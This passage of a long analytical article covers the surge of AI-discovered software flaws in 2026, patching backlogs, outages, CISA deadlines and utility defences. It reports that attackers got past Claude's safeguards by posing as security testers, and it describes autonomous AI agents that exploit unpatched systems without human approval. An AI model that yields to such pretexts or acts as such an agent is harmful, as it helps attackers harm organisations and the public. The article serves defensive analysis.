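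If the team fixes the most dangerous fifth first, no dangerous flaw has to wait, and the team still has time for 40 other reports a month. Even if it uses that time, the backlog grows by 40 a month, as it did at the start, because setting priorities changes which flaws are waiting but not how many.

The policy works until reports triple, when the dangerous fifth takes up all the team's time. If reports rose tenfold, as Anthropic told security teams to plan for, 200 dangerous ones would arrive each month and 140 would go unfixed. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who is now an investor, said in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that AI already lets companies find ten times as many vulnerabilities, though she gave no data. The example also optimistically assumes that the team can recognise the dangerous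 fifth without spending time on the rest.

### What holds up each stage

Triage needs experienced people, because a report can be right about the code and still not describe a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers found this with most of the reports they received. AI has probably added more triage work than it has removed. Microsoft told the American investigative newsroom ProPublica that it had invested in more staff and in AI tools for triage, but did not say how much time the tools save.

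AI should help more with writing the fix. In an early progress report on Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before, though that comparison covers the two tasks together. Microsoft plans to use Mythos in its own development process, partly to write fixes, according to CPO Magazine. But a repair can break other programs that rely on the old behaviour. This worry held up PHP's developers for two years, and they would have faced the same choice even if a model had drafted ten possible patches.

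Models can help test a repair by attacking the repaired program and looking for ways around the fix, as Wiz's models did with the PHP patches. It is much harder to reproduce in a laboratory a live system with millions of users at the busiest hour on several generations of machines, and some faults take months to appear.

Finished fixes often wait for a release date. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes once a month, on Patch Tuesday, so that customers can plan the work. When several suppliers share a flaw, they need to publish together, because attackers can use the first patch to find the flaw in the other suppliers' products. AI does little to shorten this wait, and it makes an accidental early release more dangerous, because attackers can use a model to work out an exploit from a patch within hours.

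Developers don't control when their patches are installed, and AI has probably changed this step least. Many organisations test every update themselves, and operators of industrial equipment may wait months for a maintenance stop. Some owners have no patch to install. Clubic reports that Copeland stopped issuing patches in March for its XWEB EVO controllers, which run supermarket refrigeration, although VulnCheck has published 14 flaws in them.

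Speeding up one stage may therefore just move the queue to the next. If the team in the example used AI to write 200 fixes a month but could still test only 60, only 60 would reach users.

### Microsoft's "mad dash"

In mid-May 2026, dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met to discuss what Mythos Preview had found in the company's code. ProPublica viewed a recording. A manager said the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them. In April it had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents, and even more in the first half of May. Microsoft had also found hundreds of critical or important bugs in other products, such as Teams and Copilot, and had not yet patched most of them.

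The SharePoint group planned to fix the critical bugs first, then the important ones in August, and then about 300 rated moderate. The 90 critical bugs were about a sixth of the total, so Microsoft was prioritizing much as the invented team did with its most dangerous fifth. The documents ProPublica saw include a plan to fix the moderate bugs eventually but don't mention the low-severity ones, so CPO Magazine went too far when it wrote that Microsoft had indefinitely put off everything rated moderate or below.

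The engineers were in a hurry because they expected the public, including attackers, to get Mythos at the start of June. Anthropic expanded Glasswing instead. One employee took comfort in thinking that attackers did not have Microsoft's source code, but colleagues replied that parts of it had leaked over the years.

Staffing was a problem before AI. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives reports of flaws, has long had too few people, according to ProPublica. Former employees blamed a corporate philosophy that treats security repairs as a cost and new products as the source of profit. Microsoft would not discuss its staffing decisions but said it had invested in keeping customers secure.

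Since that meeting, Microsoft has released far more fixes. It published more than 200 in June, a record at the time, and 622 in July. October's batch was larger than November's, according to Clubic. Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November by the 18th, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security company Qualys.

A rich company can evidently increase its repairs several times over within half a year, which counts against the bleakest reading of Clinton's warning. But Microsoft declined to tell ProPublica how many bugs it had patched since the May meeting, so outsiders don't know whether its backlog is shrinking. Its customers also have more to test. Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so customers don't install 1,200 separate patches, but an update with more changes can go wrong in more ways.

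Microsoft's order of priority is itself risky. Dustin Childs, who runs a programme that pays researchers for reporting bugs, counted only seven low- or moderate-severity flaws among July's fixes, and attackers were already exploiting one of them. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that an attacker can chain four minor flaws into a serious one. Nguyen wants companies to assign staff to flaws of every severity. Microsoft replied that it has long taken chaining into account and that AI is making it reconsider how it rates lesser flaws.

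Nguyen is right about chaining, as Anthropic's attack on Chrome demonstrated, but most teams lack the capacity to fix everything. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck draws the opposite conclusion to Nguyen. Since attackers are known to have used so few of the registered flaws, Bressers advises defenders with few resources to work out which ones matter first. For a small organisation this is the only practical course. Microsoft has the resources to do more, and a flaw it doesn't fix leaves all its customers exposed.

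### Seven outages in six days

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, air traffic, banking and the NSA. Many people suspected an attack, while others blamed the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* lists seven outages. The causes of some became clearer in the following weeks.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause | Link to security patching |
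|---|---|---|---|
| 12–14 November | Microsoft 365 | A hidden defect in a July fix, set off by extra traffic | None shown |
| 13 November | US air traffic communications | A contractor forced a new router into service on a faulty line | None |
| 13–14 November | Workday, a payroll and personnel service | A backup or recovery test, according to an unconfirmed account | Unknown |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Possible |
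| 16 November | United Airlines | None given by the airline | Unknown |
| 17 November | The NSA's classified internal network | A patch for PHP, according to the Director of National Intelligence | Yes, on that account |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update | Unknown |

Microsoft's July fix changed the gateway servers that pass traffic to Microsoft 365. It left a defect that could freeze a server under heavy load, especially a newer one with many processor cores. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams moved to the gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason. When American traffic peaked, servers began to freeze, and automatic systems sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then froze too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America had stopped responding,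 according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, and some British hospitals had to cancel operations. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, put the losses at about $7 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft said the cause was "not related to cyber or AI". The faulty fix was not rushed, since Microsoft had introduced it gradually over several weeks and it then ran for more than three months without trouble.

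**Air traffic.** Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explained the ground stop to Congress on 1 December. On 21 October a technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a new communications device in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician tried again on 13 November without knowing that the fibre-optic line had a fault. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford as saying that the technician "ultimately forced it through". A flood of messages then overwhelmed the network.

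Radio and radar became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres, and flights did not resume until 8:15 that evening. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. The work was meant to replace an ageing copper line about to go out of service, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, and was unrelated to flaws found by AI.

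JPMorgan Chase blamed its outage on a software bug in hardware on its own premises. Other banks mainly had trouble with transactions that involved Chase. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced the failure to software Chase had released earlier that day. Nobody has said publicly whether that release contained security patches. Jonathan Gould, who heads the federal bank regulator, called the outage "an isolated incident". But *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) also quotes an unnamed person at a major bank who said the bank was rushing to deal with a wave of patches.

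The NSA outage is the clearest case for the patching theory. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that some of the agency's systems did not restart as expected after patches for PHP. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites two sources who said the network was running again, but according to Freedom Bunker's *Something Is Very Wrong At The NSA* (2026), NBC's sources said on 19 November that it was still down for a third day.

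Even here, "rushed" may be the wrong word. Clayton dated the PHP affair to about ten days before the outage, but the patches had been available for 27 days. The network is not connected to the internet, so a stranger could not have attacked it as strangers attacked public websites. The NSA probably had time to test, though how much testing it did is not public. One person said the network had already been unstable for weeks.

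### Was rushed patching to blame?

Officials consistently denied an attack. Clayton said on 18 November that the failures were neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated effort by another country. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that hostile actors had caused them or that they were linked, according to The Rio Times' *Rubio Sees No Evidence of US Outage Hack* (2026). Some members of Congress wanted more detail, and at that point no published investigation had tested these statements. Later findings from Microsoft and the FAA support the officials' statements about those two outages.

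Officials were less consistent about patching. Clayton told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related, yet Clayton and Rubio also said patching was disrupting systems. The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости* relays a Washington Sun report, based on three sources, that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that repairs to flaws found by AI had caused the failures. An unnamed congressional official said organisations were installing more fixes at once than their systems could handle.

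Bank executives and the NSA are reliable sources on what happened on their own networks, so the theory is fairly credible for the NSA and plausible for Chase. But they are in no position to explain a router failure in Arkansas or a defect in Microsoft's gateways, and the detailed accounts of both contradict the theory.

Most of the known causes of the outages involved somebody changing a complicated system, and every patch is a change. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and alter components that everything else depends on. If the number of such changes keeps rising, outages should become more common even if each change is as safe as before.

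### Patching fast or testing first

Whether an owner should test a patch before installing it depends on the costs of a delay and of a faulty update. Suppose a web shop faces a 1% chance of a break-in for each day it goes without a patch, and a break-in would cost $100,000. Each day of waiting then costs $1,000 on average, so three days of testing would cost $3,000. Testing would cut the chance that the update takes the shop offline from 5% to 1%. If going offline costs $20,000, testing saves only $800 on average, so the shop should install the patch at once.

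On an internal server that outsiders can't reach, the daily chance of a break-in might be 0.01%. Waiting three days would then cost only $30, so testing is worthwhile. A payment company whose outage would cost $500,000 should also test, even if its server is exposed, because testing saves it $20,000. But if AI helped attackers raise the daily chance of a break-in to 10%, waiting three days would cost more than $20,000, so even the payment company should patch immediately.

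This choice is easier when a system is cut off from the internet, because each day of delay is less risky and the owner has more time to test. That is a good argument for the advice Clinton gave in August about the most sensitive networks.

Another common compromise is to install an update on a few machines first and watch them. Microsoft did this with its July fix but still missed a problem. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft as explaining that its load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores, where the problem was less severe. Longer tests on the same machines might well have missed it too.

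Being able to undo a bad change also helps, but Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse one that was months old, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Engineers had to take servers out of service in groups, restart them, apply a new fix and restart them again. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to divide its gateways into smaller sections so that a failure in one spreads less far. That would limit the damage from faulty patches that testing misses.

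### CISA's new deadlines

The US government had already changed its own patching rules in June. Since 2021, CISA had required federal agencies to fix every flaw in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within set periods. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off low-risk ones. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the urgency by four questions:

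- Can people reach the machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA still sets fixed deadlines, although Clubic describes the change as the end of them. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, they now range from 3 to 60 days, depending on the answers. Agencies can leave the least urgent flaws until the next major upgrade. Taking a system off the internet can change its deadline. Agencies must sometimes also check whether an attacker got in before the patch.

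The directive follows the same reasoning as the web shop example. It gives agencies time to test patches unless a delay would be dangerous, in which case they must act quickly. For the most urgent cases, CISA's guidance recommends collecting evidence and applying critical patches within 2 to 24 hours after a flaw enters the catalogue, which leaves little time for testing.

One weakness is that a flaw enters the catalogue only after attackers have used it. The PHP2Shell flaws, for example, were added six days after the patches came out. The other three questions partly make up for this, and CISA, the FBI and the NSA had already urged everyone to patch on 21 October. Nguyen's objection applies here too, because several flaws that agencies have put off fixing could together give an attacker a way in.

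The directive covers civilian agencies and exempts national security systems, so its deadlines can't explain the NSA's outage. Agencies had 180 days to prepare, so the new deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026. Companies that sell cloud services to the government must adopt matching rules by the same date, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves those services.

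## Are attackers using the same tools?

Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that become public, but the number they exploit has grown quickly in 2026. By mid-November, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities exploited in the wild, according to Clubic, compared with 884 in all of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). Clubic describes the exploited share as stable at around 1.4%.

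### A stable share of a growing total

Even if attackers exploit the same share of flaws, defenders have more urgent work when the total grows. At 1.4%, a rise from 50,000 flaws to 100,000 would increase the number needing urgent attention from 700 to 1,400.

Something close to this happened during 2026. Garrity counted 495 additions to the catalogue in the first half of the year, or about 82 a month. Another 868 followed in the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. The register of all known flaws grew by a similar factor, so the ratio between the two hardly changed. The ratio has not been stable over a longer period, however, and was 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

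Part of the jump may come from closer monitoring. The catalogue grows when somebody reports an attack, and in the first half of the year 79 different sources were the first to report at least one. But Google's own count of exploited zero-days also jumped, to 22 in August from about 11 per month earlier in the year and eight per month in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). August could be an outlier, but these figures make it hard to argue that discovery has sped up and attacks have not.

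It is unclear whether AI caused the increase. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that confirmed attacks on newly published severe flaws had already doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146, before Mythos Preview came out.

The 1.4% is also easy to misread, because the two counts do not cover the same flaws. CNA (2026) reports that attackers had used 1,363 "of those" 100,000 flaws published this year. Clubic's version, that VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue this year, fits the data better, because many additions are old flaws that attackers have only now taken up. Garrity breaks the additions down by how long each flaw had been public when the first evidence of an attack appeared:

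| Time since publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (attacked on the day of publication or earlier) | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to a year | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

In 2025, only 47.7% of the additions had a CVE number from that year. If the proportion is the same in 2026, attackers have used about 650 of this year's entries, or 0.65%. That share will rise as attackers start using more flaws from 2026 over the coming years.

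### Are attacks coming sooner?

The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Clubic reports that VulnCheck has measured an even shorter delay since the summer. In one recent case, VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded an exploitation attempt 1 hour and 40 minutes after a set of flaws appeared in the US government's database.

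The median fell mainly because flaws more than a year old made up less of the total, so the drop does not mean that every attack now comes 40 days earlier. Attackers exploited 38% of the flaws within a month of publication in 2025 and 39% in the first half of 2026. The share of attacks on or before the day of publication fell.

One row of the table does look like a change in behaviour. In six months, attackers began exploiting 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication, almost as many as the 80 in all of 2025. One would expect such an increase if attackers were using AI models to work out exploits from patches. The numbers are small, though, and Garrity concluded at mid-year that early exploitation was holding steady at roughly 200 flaws. That was reasonable at the time, but most of the year's growth came later.

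Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws traced to AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. So flaws found by AI do not seem more dangerous than others. But nearly all of these flaws were reported to get them fixed, and the count does not include any that a criminal found with a model and kept secret.

Software flaws are also only one of the ways attackers get in. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of break-ins, lists them as the most common, at 31% of data breaches.

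### An exploit that Google stopped in May

Anthropic described an early case of AI-assisted attack in November 2025. A group it linked to the Chinese state had got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm running defensive tests. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic was in a good position to know what the model had done because the attackers used its own service, but outsiders cannot verify the percentage.

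Google had less direct evidence when it announced in May 2026 that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a program meant for mass attacks on a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The exploit would have let an intruder with a valid password skip the second login check. Google told the tool's makers, who released a patch.

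The researchers had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. They cited the code's many textbook-style explanatory comments and its inclusion of a CVSS score that did not exist. They did not think the model was Google's own Gemini.

The program's style is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for help with the code. Google argues that a model found the flaw too, because it was a contradiction in the vulnerable software's logic, and language models notice such contradictions more easily than older tools do. That makes AI discovery plausible but doesn't prove it.

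Google wrote that it "may have prevented" the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered it. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, expected many more such exploits for every one Google could trace, which may be right, though nobody can count them.

### The automated attack that Google described in November

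Google's researchers said they had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, in a report covered in September by Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In the closest case, an attacker using AI agents took under six hours to plan, build and carry out an operation that stole several thousand passwords and other credentials.

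On 16 November they reported that this had changed. They had found a system, which they named exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It watched for new patches to popular web software, worked out what each one fixed, and attacked sites that had not yet installed it, all without requiring human approval.

Here the evidence of AI use is strong, because the researchers had the software and could see that it was connected to several language models. There is much less evidence of what the attacks achieved. Victims' data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, but Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* (2026) notes that Google has published neither a list of victims nor the number of successful break-ins. The headlines about Russian-speaking hackers rely on comments in the code, which another group could have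 written or copied.

Google's analysts had sounded calmer earlier in the year. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that in March Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Even in November, Hultquist said attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed flaws, only much faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

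Google now expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, between February and May 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, gives only the shorter period. Current systems are noisy and leave recognisable traces, so defenders have a chance to notice them. Google sells protection against such attacks, so its forecast deserves the same caution as Anthropic's.

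### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

ARTEX is a free program that uses AI agents to test a network's defences. Its developer published it in July 2026. On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals and spies were using it by August. ARTEX has no model of its own and must connect to another company's, so if investigators find that attackers ran it during a break-in, they can be fairly sure the attackers used AI.

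iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists four campaigns:

| Target | Who reported it | Size of the campaign | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software | Microsoft and the security firm Huntress | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised |
| Organisations in 14 countries, by a Chinese espionage group | The security firm CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations | At least nine compromised |
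| Three South Korean banks | FBI | Three banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| Organisations attacked by a South Korean gang | South Korean police, who arrested seven suspects | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, mostly with ARTEX |

The ARTEX cases are more serious evidence than either of Google's because they involve real victims, but some reports exaggerated them. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reported that the ConnectWise attack had given access to more than 2,250 customers. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) explains that the attackers tried to sign in to that many customers' systems. By Huntress's count, they got into about 7% of them.

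The FBI also said that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that this figure describes the fastest cases and is not an average.

Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon recorded AI agents on its decoy systems. It had only moderate confidence that the tool was ARTEX, and it could not verify what the agents reported achieving elsewhere. Models sometimes report flaws that do not exist, so an attacker's records of success may be wrong too.

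None of these reports shows that the attackers relied on flaws newly discovered by AI. In the ConnectWise case they used stolen application identities, and the South Korean banks lacked basic protections such as two-factor authentication. ARTEX is good at finding systems that nobody has looked at for years, such as supplier portals and old services. The cases therefore support Clinton's advice about basic security better than the prediction of a flood of flaws.

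### Who gains more from AI?

In April, hours after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a researcher who had just finished a study of AI-enabled attacks decided that the study's warnings had been too mild. In a resulting essay for War on the Rocks, a national security publication, the researcher argues that attackers will gain more than defenders, because an attacker has to find only one usable flaw in a system, while a defender has to find and repair every flaw, everywhere, before anyone else finds it.

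Taken literally, this argument is too pessimistic about single machines. Anthropic's attack on Chrome needed four flaws in a row, and repairing any one of them would have stopped it. But the argument works well for large numbers of targets. The espionage group that CrowdStrike followed failed, as far as anyone knows, against about 95% of the organisations it attacked, but its nine successes may have been enough for the group.

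Attackers also don't need to test their exploits. After the PHP patches came out in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of them useless and probably written by AI. The failures did almost no harm to whoever wrote them, but defenders had to check which exploits worked. A faulty patch can do far more harm, as Microsoft's customers discovered in November. Verizon found that the median time to install a patch had grown by 11 days in a year, and finding vulnerabilities faster will not help owners who take longer to patch them.

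Patches also give attackers an advantage. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) reports Google's explanation that models are especially effective against flaws that already have a patch, because there is much less material to search than when hunting for unknown flaws. If exploit_agent worked as Google describes, its operator was relying on this advantage.

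Defenders have some advantages, including access to their own source code. A company can have a model search its programs before release, when no attacker has seen them. This gives makers of commercial software a head start, although attackers can analyse finished programs and source code sometimes leaks. Open-source projects don't have this head start because anyone can read their code, and the tool that criminals planned to attack in May was open source.

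Early access to the strongest models has probably mattered more. In Hacktron's test with a PHP exploit, only commercial models succeeded, and the FBI found that attackers mostly ran ARTEX with cheap Chinese models. So far, then, many attackers have worked with weaker tools than the defenders in Project Glasswing. How long that lasts depends on when freely available models catch up.

The best long-term argument for defenders is that repairs are permanent. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, every attacker loses it, including any government that had kept it secret for years. The low number of attacks on flaws found with AI is consistent with this argument, but it would also be low if attackers had not tried them yet. A repair also protects only the computers where somebody installs it. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, 55 had been public for more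 than four years.

Garrity thinks defenders have the advantage "for now". Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) presents his view as a correction to fears of a "vulnpocalypse". Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, says AI helps attackers but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders.

Both views are convincing for companies that write software and can afford to repair it, but much less so for the organisations that use it. A hospital with one overworked administrator doesn't benefit from Microsoft fixing a flaw until it installs the patch, and in the meantime, releasing the patch makes the hospital easier to attack. AI is probably widening the gap between defenders who patch quickly and the many who don't.

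### Did AI companies create the danger?

When a reader blamed Anthropic, Clinton replied, "We tried to warn the world." The reply answers the suspicion that Anthropic kept quiet about the danger, which it plainly did not, but doesn't explain why the company kept building the models when it expected that danger.

Clinton relied on the claim that it was always going to be this way, which has some support. Mythos Preview became good at hacking because it became good at programming, and nearly every AI company wants models that can program. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped find the PHP flaws without help from Anthropic's models. If Anthropic had stopped in 2025, another company would very likely have reached the same point.

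But it might have got there later, and Clinton himself says defenders lack time. If organisations have to hold on for 18 months, another six months to prepare would have helped a great deal. Competition also speeds up all the companies, so each helps to bring about the result it can call inevitable. Häggström was right to object to the fatalism, even if one company's restraint would have achieved less than he hopes.

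Attackers have used models from more than one company. They used Claude in the November 2025 campaign, and one attacker used ARTEX together with agents running Anthropic's Claude Code against the South Korean banks. But the FBI found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek far more often on the attackers' systems, and nobody has identified the model behind the exploit in May.

Defensive work can also add to the danger. When Glasswing's partners fix a flaw in widely used software, attackers can now use AI to work out the flaw from the patch. Leaving the flaws unfixed would be worse, because others would find them. The burden falls mostly on people who had no say, such as volunteer maintainers and the owners of systems that are hard to update.

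### What the companies have done about misuse

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public gave large software makers more time but also kept the model from smaller defenders. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, a town's waterworks or a regional hospital had no official way to get a scan with the model and would often lack the staff to act on the results. Google's similar Fairwind programme gives verified defenders access to advanced hacking abilities.

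Vetting can fail because a security tester and an attacker may ask a model for the same thing. The group that misused Claude in 2025 got its help by claiming to be security testers. Stricter checks would stop more attackers but also turn away more honest researchers, who often work alone and have no employer to vouch for them.

The companies also block misuse when they see it. Google closes the accounts of attackers who use Gemini and says it has used what it learned from them to strengthen the model's safeguards. This raises attackers' costs. In September, Google's researchers named the price of good models and computing power as one of the main obstacles for criminals.

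Some attackers avoid the cost of running AI models by charging it to companies they have broken into. Mandiant dealt with several such cases in 2026. The fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and in the worst cases reached $1 million. Attackers also buy access from resellers who hide the customer's identity, so closing one account may only send them to another.

No company can close an account on a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. The operator of exploit_agent used some such models alongside commercial ones. The developer of ARTEX withdrew the original version from GitHub on 8 October, but copies were already circulating. A month later, researchers could still find more than 1,600 of its control panels on the open internet.

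## Can water and electricity systems be protected in time?

The fictional water company that took 82 days to update its Formbox server was fairly quick for its industry. In Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*, Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security firm Huntress explained that owners of industrial equipment often leave its built-in software unchanged for years because an update could stop a process that works.

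Utilities buy operational technology to last. Substations and grid controls often run software written years or decades ago, before security was a priority, as the trade magazine POWER notes in Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026). A waterworks also has to keep the taps running. Hitachi (2026), which builds control systems for railways and power companies, says that systems are hard to shut down for patching because infrastructure can't tolerate long stoppages. The owner also depends on the supplier to confirm that an update works with the particular installation and with other companies' equipment. For some products still in use, the supplier no longer makes updates.

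Getting patches from suppliers faster doesn't help much if a utility can install them only during maintenance stops. A water company with four stops a year would install a patch about 45 days after receiving it, on average, while attackers may need only hours to build an exploit. Clinton's prediction that there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure is therefore plausible for many utilities, and to some extent it was already true before AI.

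### The notice that Clinton was answering

Clinton's August post was a reply to a warning about Siemens S7 controllers, which run machinery in waterworks, power plants and factories. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency), describes how the attackers work. They find exposed controllers on Censys or ZoomEye, services that catalogue devices reachable from the internet. They then have an AI model write scripts that use snap7, a free library for communicating with Siemens controllers. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program, and the attackers disguise them as ordinary monitoring software.

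The agencies believed the attackers were mainly preparing for later. They learn how a plant works by reading a controller's data, so they can disrupt the plant when they choose. The campaign had no confirmed destructive attacks at the time, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*.

The agencies also wrote that AI "dramatically" reduces the skill and time needed to attack such equipment, though they gave no measurements. *Active Threat Targeting Siemens S7 Series Programmable Logic Controllers*, by the engineering consultancy 1898 & Co., points out that the agencies named no new vulnerability. The attackers were using known flaws and default passwords. So the notice is good evidence that AI helps people attack utilities, but it doesn't support Clinton's further claim that a flood of newly found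 flaws was coming.

The danger was known before August. According to a Siemens bulletin, US agencies listed S7 controllers as possible targets on 7 April and singled out one model on 28 July. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* (2026) reports that in August attackers hit more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota in a coordinated operation blamed on Iran, and a British power plant was offline for several days.

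### What isolation would do for a water utility

Clinton's answer to the lack of time was to isolate certain networks and use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The five agencies recommend similar steps, along with patching. To see what each step achieves, suppose the water company runs twelve pumping stations from a control room. It also has an office network for email and bills, and a pump supplier who sometimes logs in from outside.

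The company first blocks all traffic from the internet to its controllers. This stops attackers who choose their victims from a catalogue of exposed devices, as those in the August notice did. The equipment costs little, but the engineer on call can no longer deal with alarms from home. Three alarms a week, each requiring a two-hour round trip, would add six hours of work a week.

The company could instead require remote users to log in through a VPN, an encrypted connection, with a second proof of identity. This saves the driving, but the VPN device is reachable from the internet and must be patched promptly. The company must also find every connection first, and the agencies warn that owners may not realise a supplier's remote access has left their controllers exposed.

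Next, the company separates the office network from the plant network, with a buffer zone where the two can exchange data. An intruder who exploits the flaw in the Formbox server then cannot reach the pumps directly. The main expense is labour, because somebody has to work out which connections the plant needs and keep the rules up to date. A mistake in those rules can halt a process by blocking a connection it needs, or let an intruder through by allowing an unnecessary one.

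The firewalls that divide networks also have software flaws, as Chinese hackers showed when they used PHP2Shell against Palo Alto firewalls. In December 2025, intruders attacked Poland's energy sector through vulnerable devices at the edge of the network, then damaged the equipment behind them. The renewable energy plants kept producing electricity, but the grid operator could no longer monitor or control them properly, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

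A data diode is typically a fibre-optic link with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the office's end. Office staff can see water levels and pump speeds but can't send commands back over the link, because their end has no transmitter. A flaw in the office's software can't change this, which is the diode's main advantage over a firewall.

The same property makes a diode inconvenient, because the receiving computer can't request lost data again, the supplier can't make repairs remotely, and updates have to enter by another route. The agencies recommend diodes only "where appropriate", for example to copy measurements out to a database. They would suit the water company's reports to the office but not the links between the control room and the pumping stations, which have to carry commands.

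| Measure | What it stops | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access from the internet | Attackers who search for exposed controllers | Driving to the site, or running a VPN | Intruders who come through the office, and forgotten supplier connections |
| Divided networks | An intruder in the office moving on to the pumps | Staff time to plan and maintain the rules | Flaws or mistakes in the firewall, and stolen logins |
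| Data diode | Any command sent back through that link | Special hardware and no remote repair | Other links, and anything that people carry in |

None of these measures stops a technician from plugging in an infected laptop or an employee from deliberately changing a setting. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached Siemens S7 controllers that had no internet connection, probably through USB sticks. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the target and a way to get the malware inside. A criminal looking for any exposed pump will usually choose a target that requires neither.

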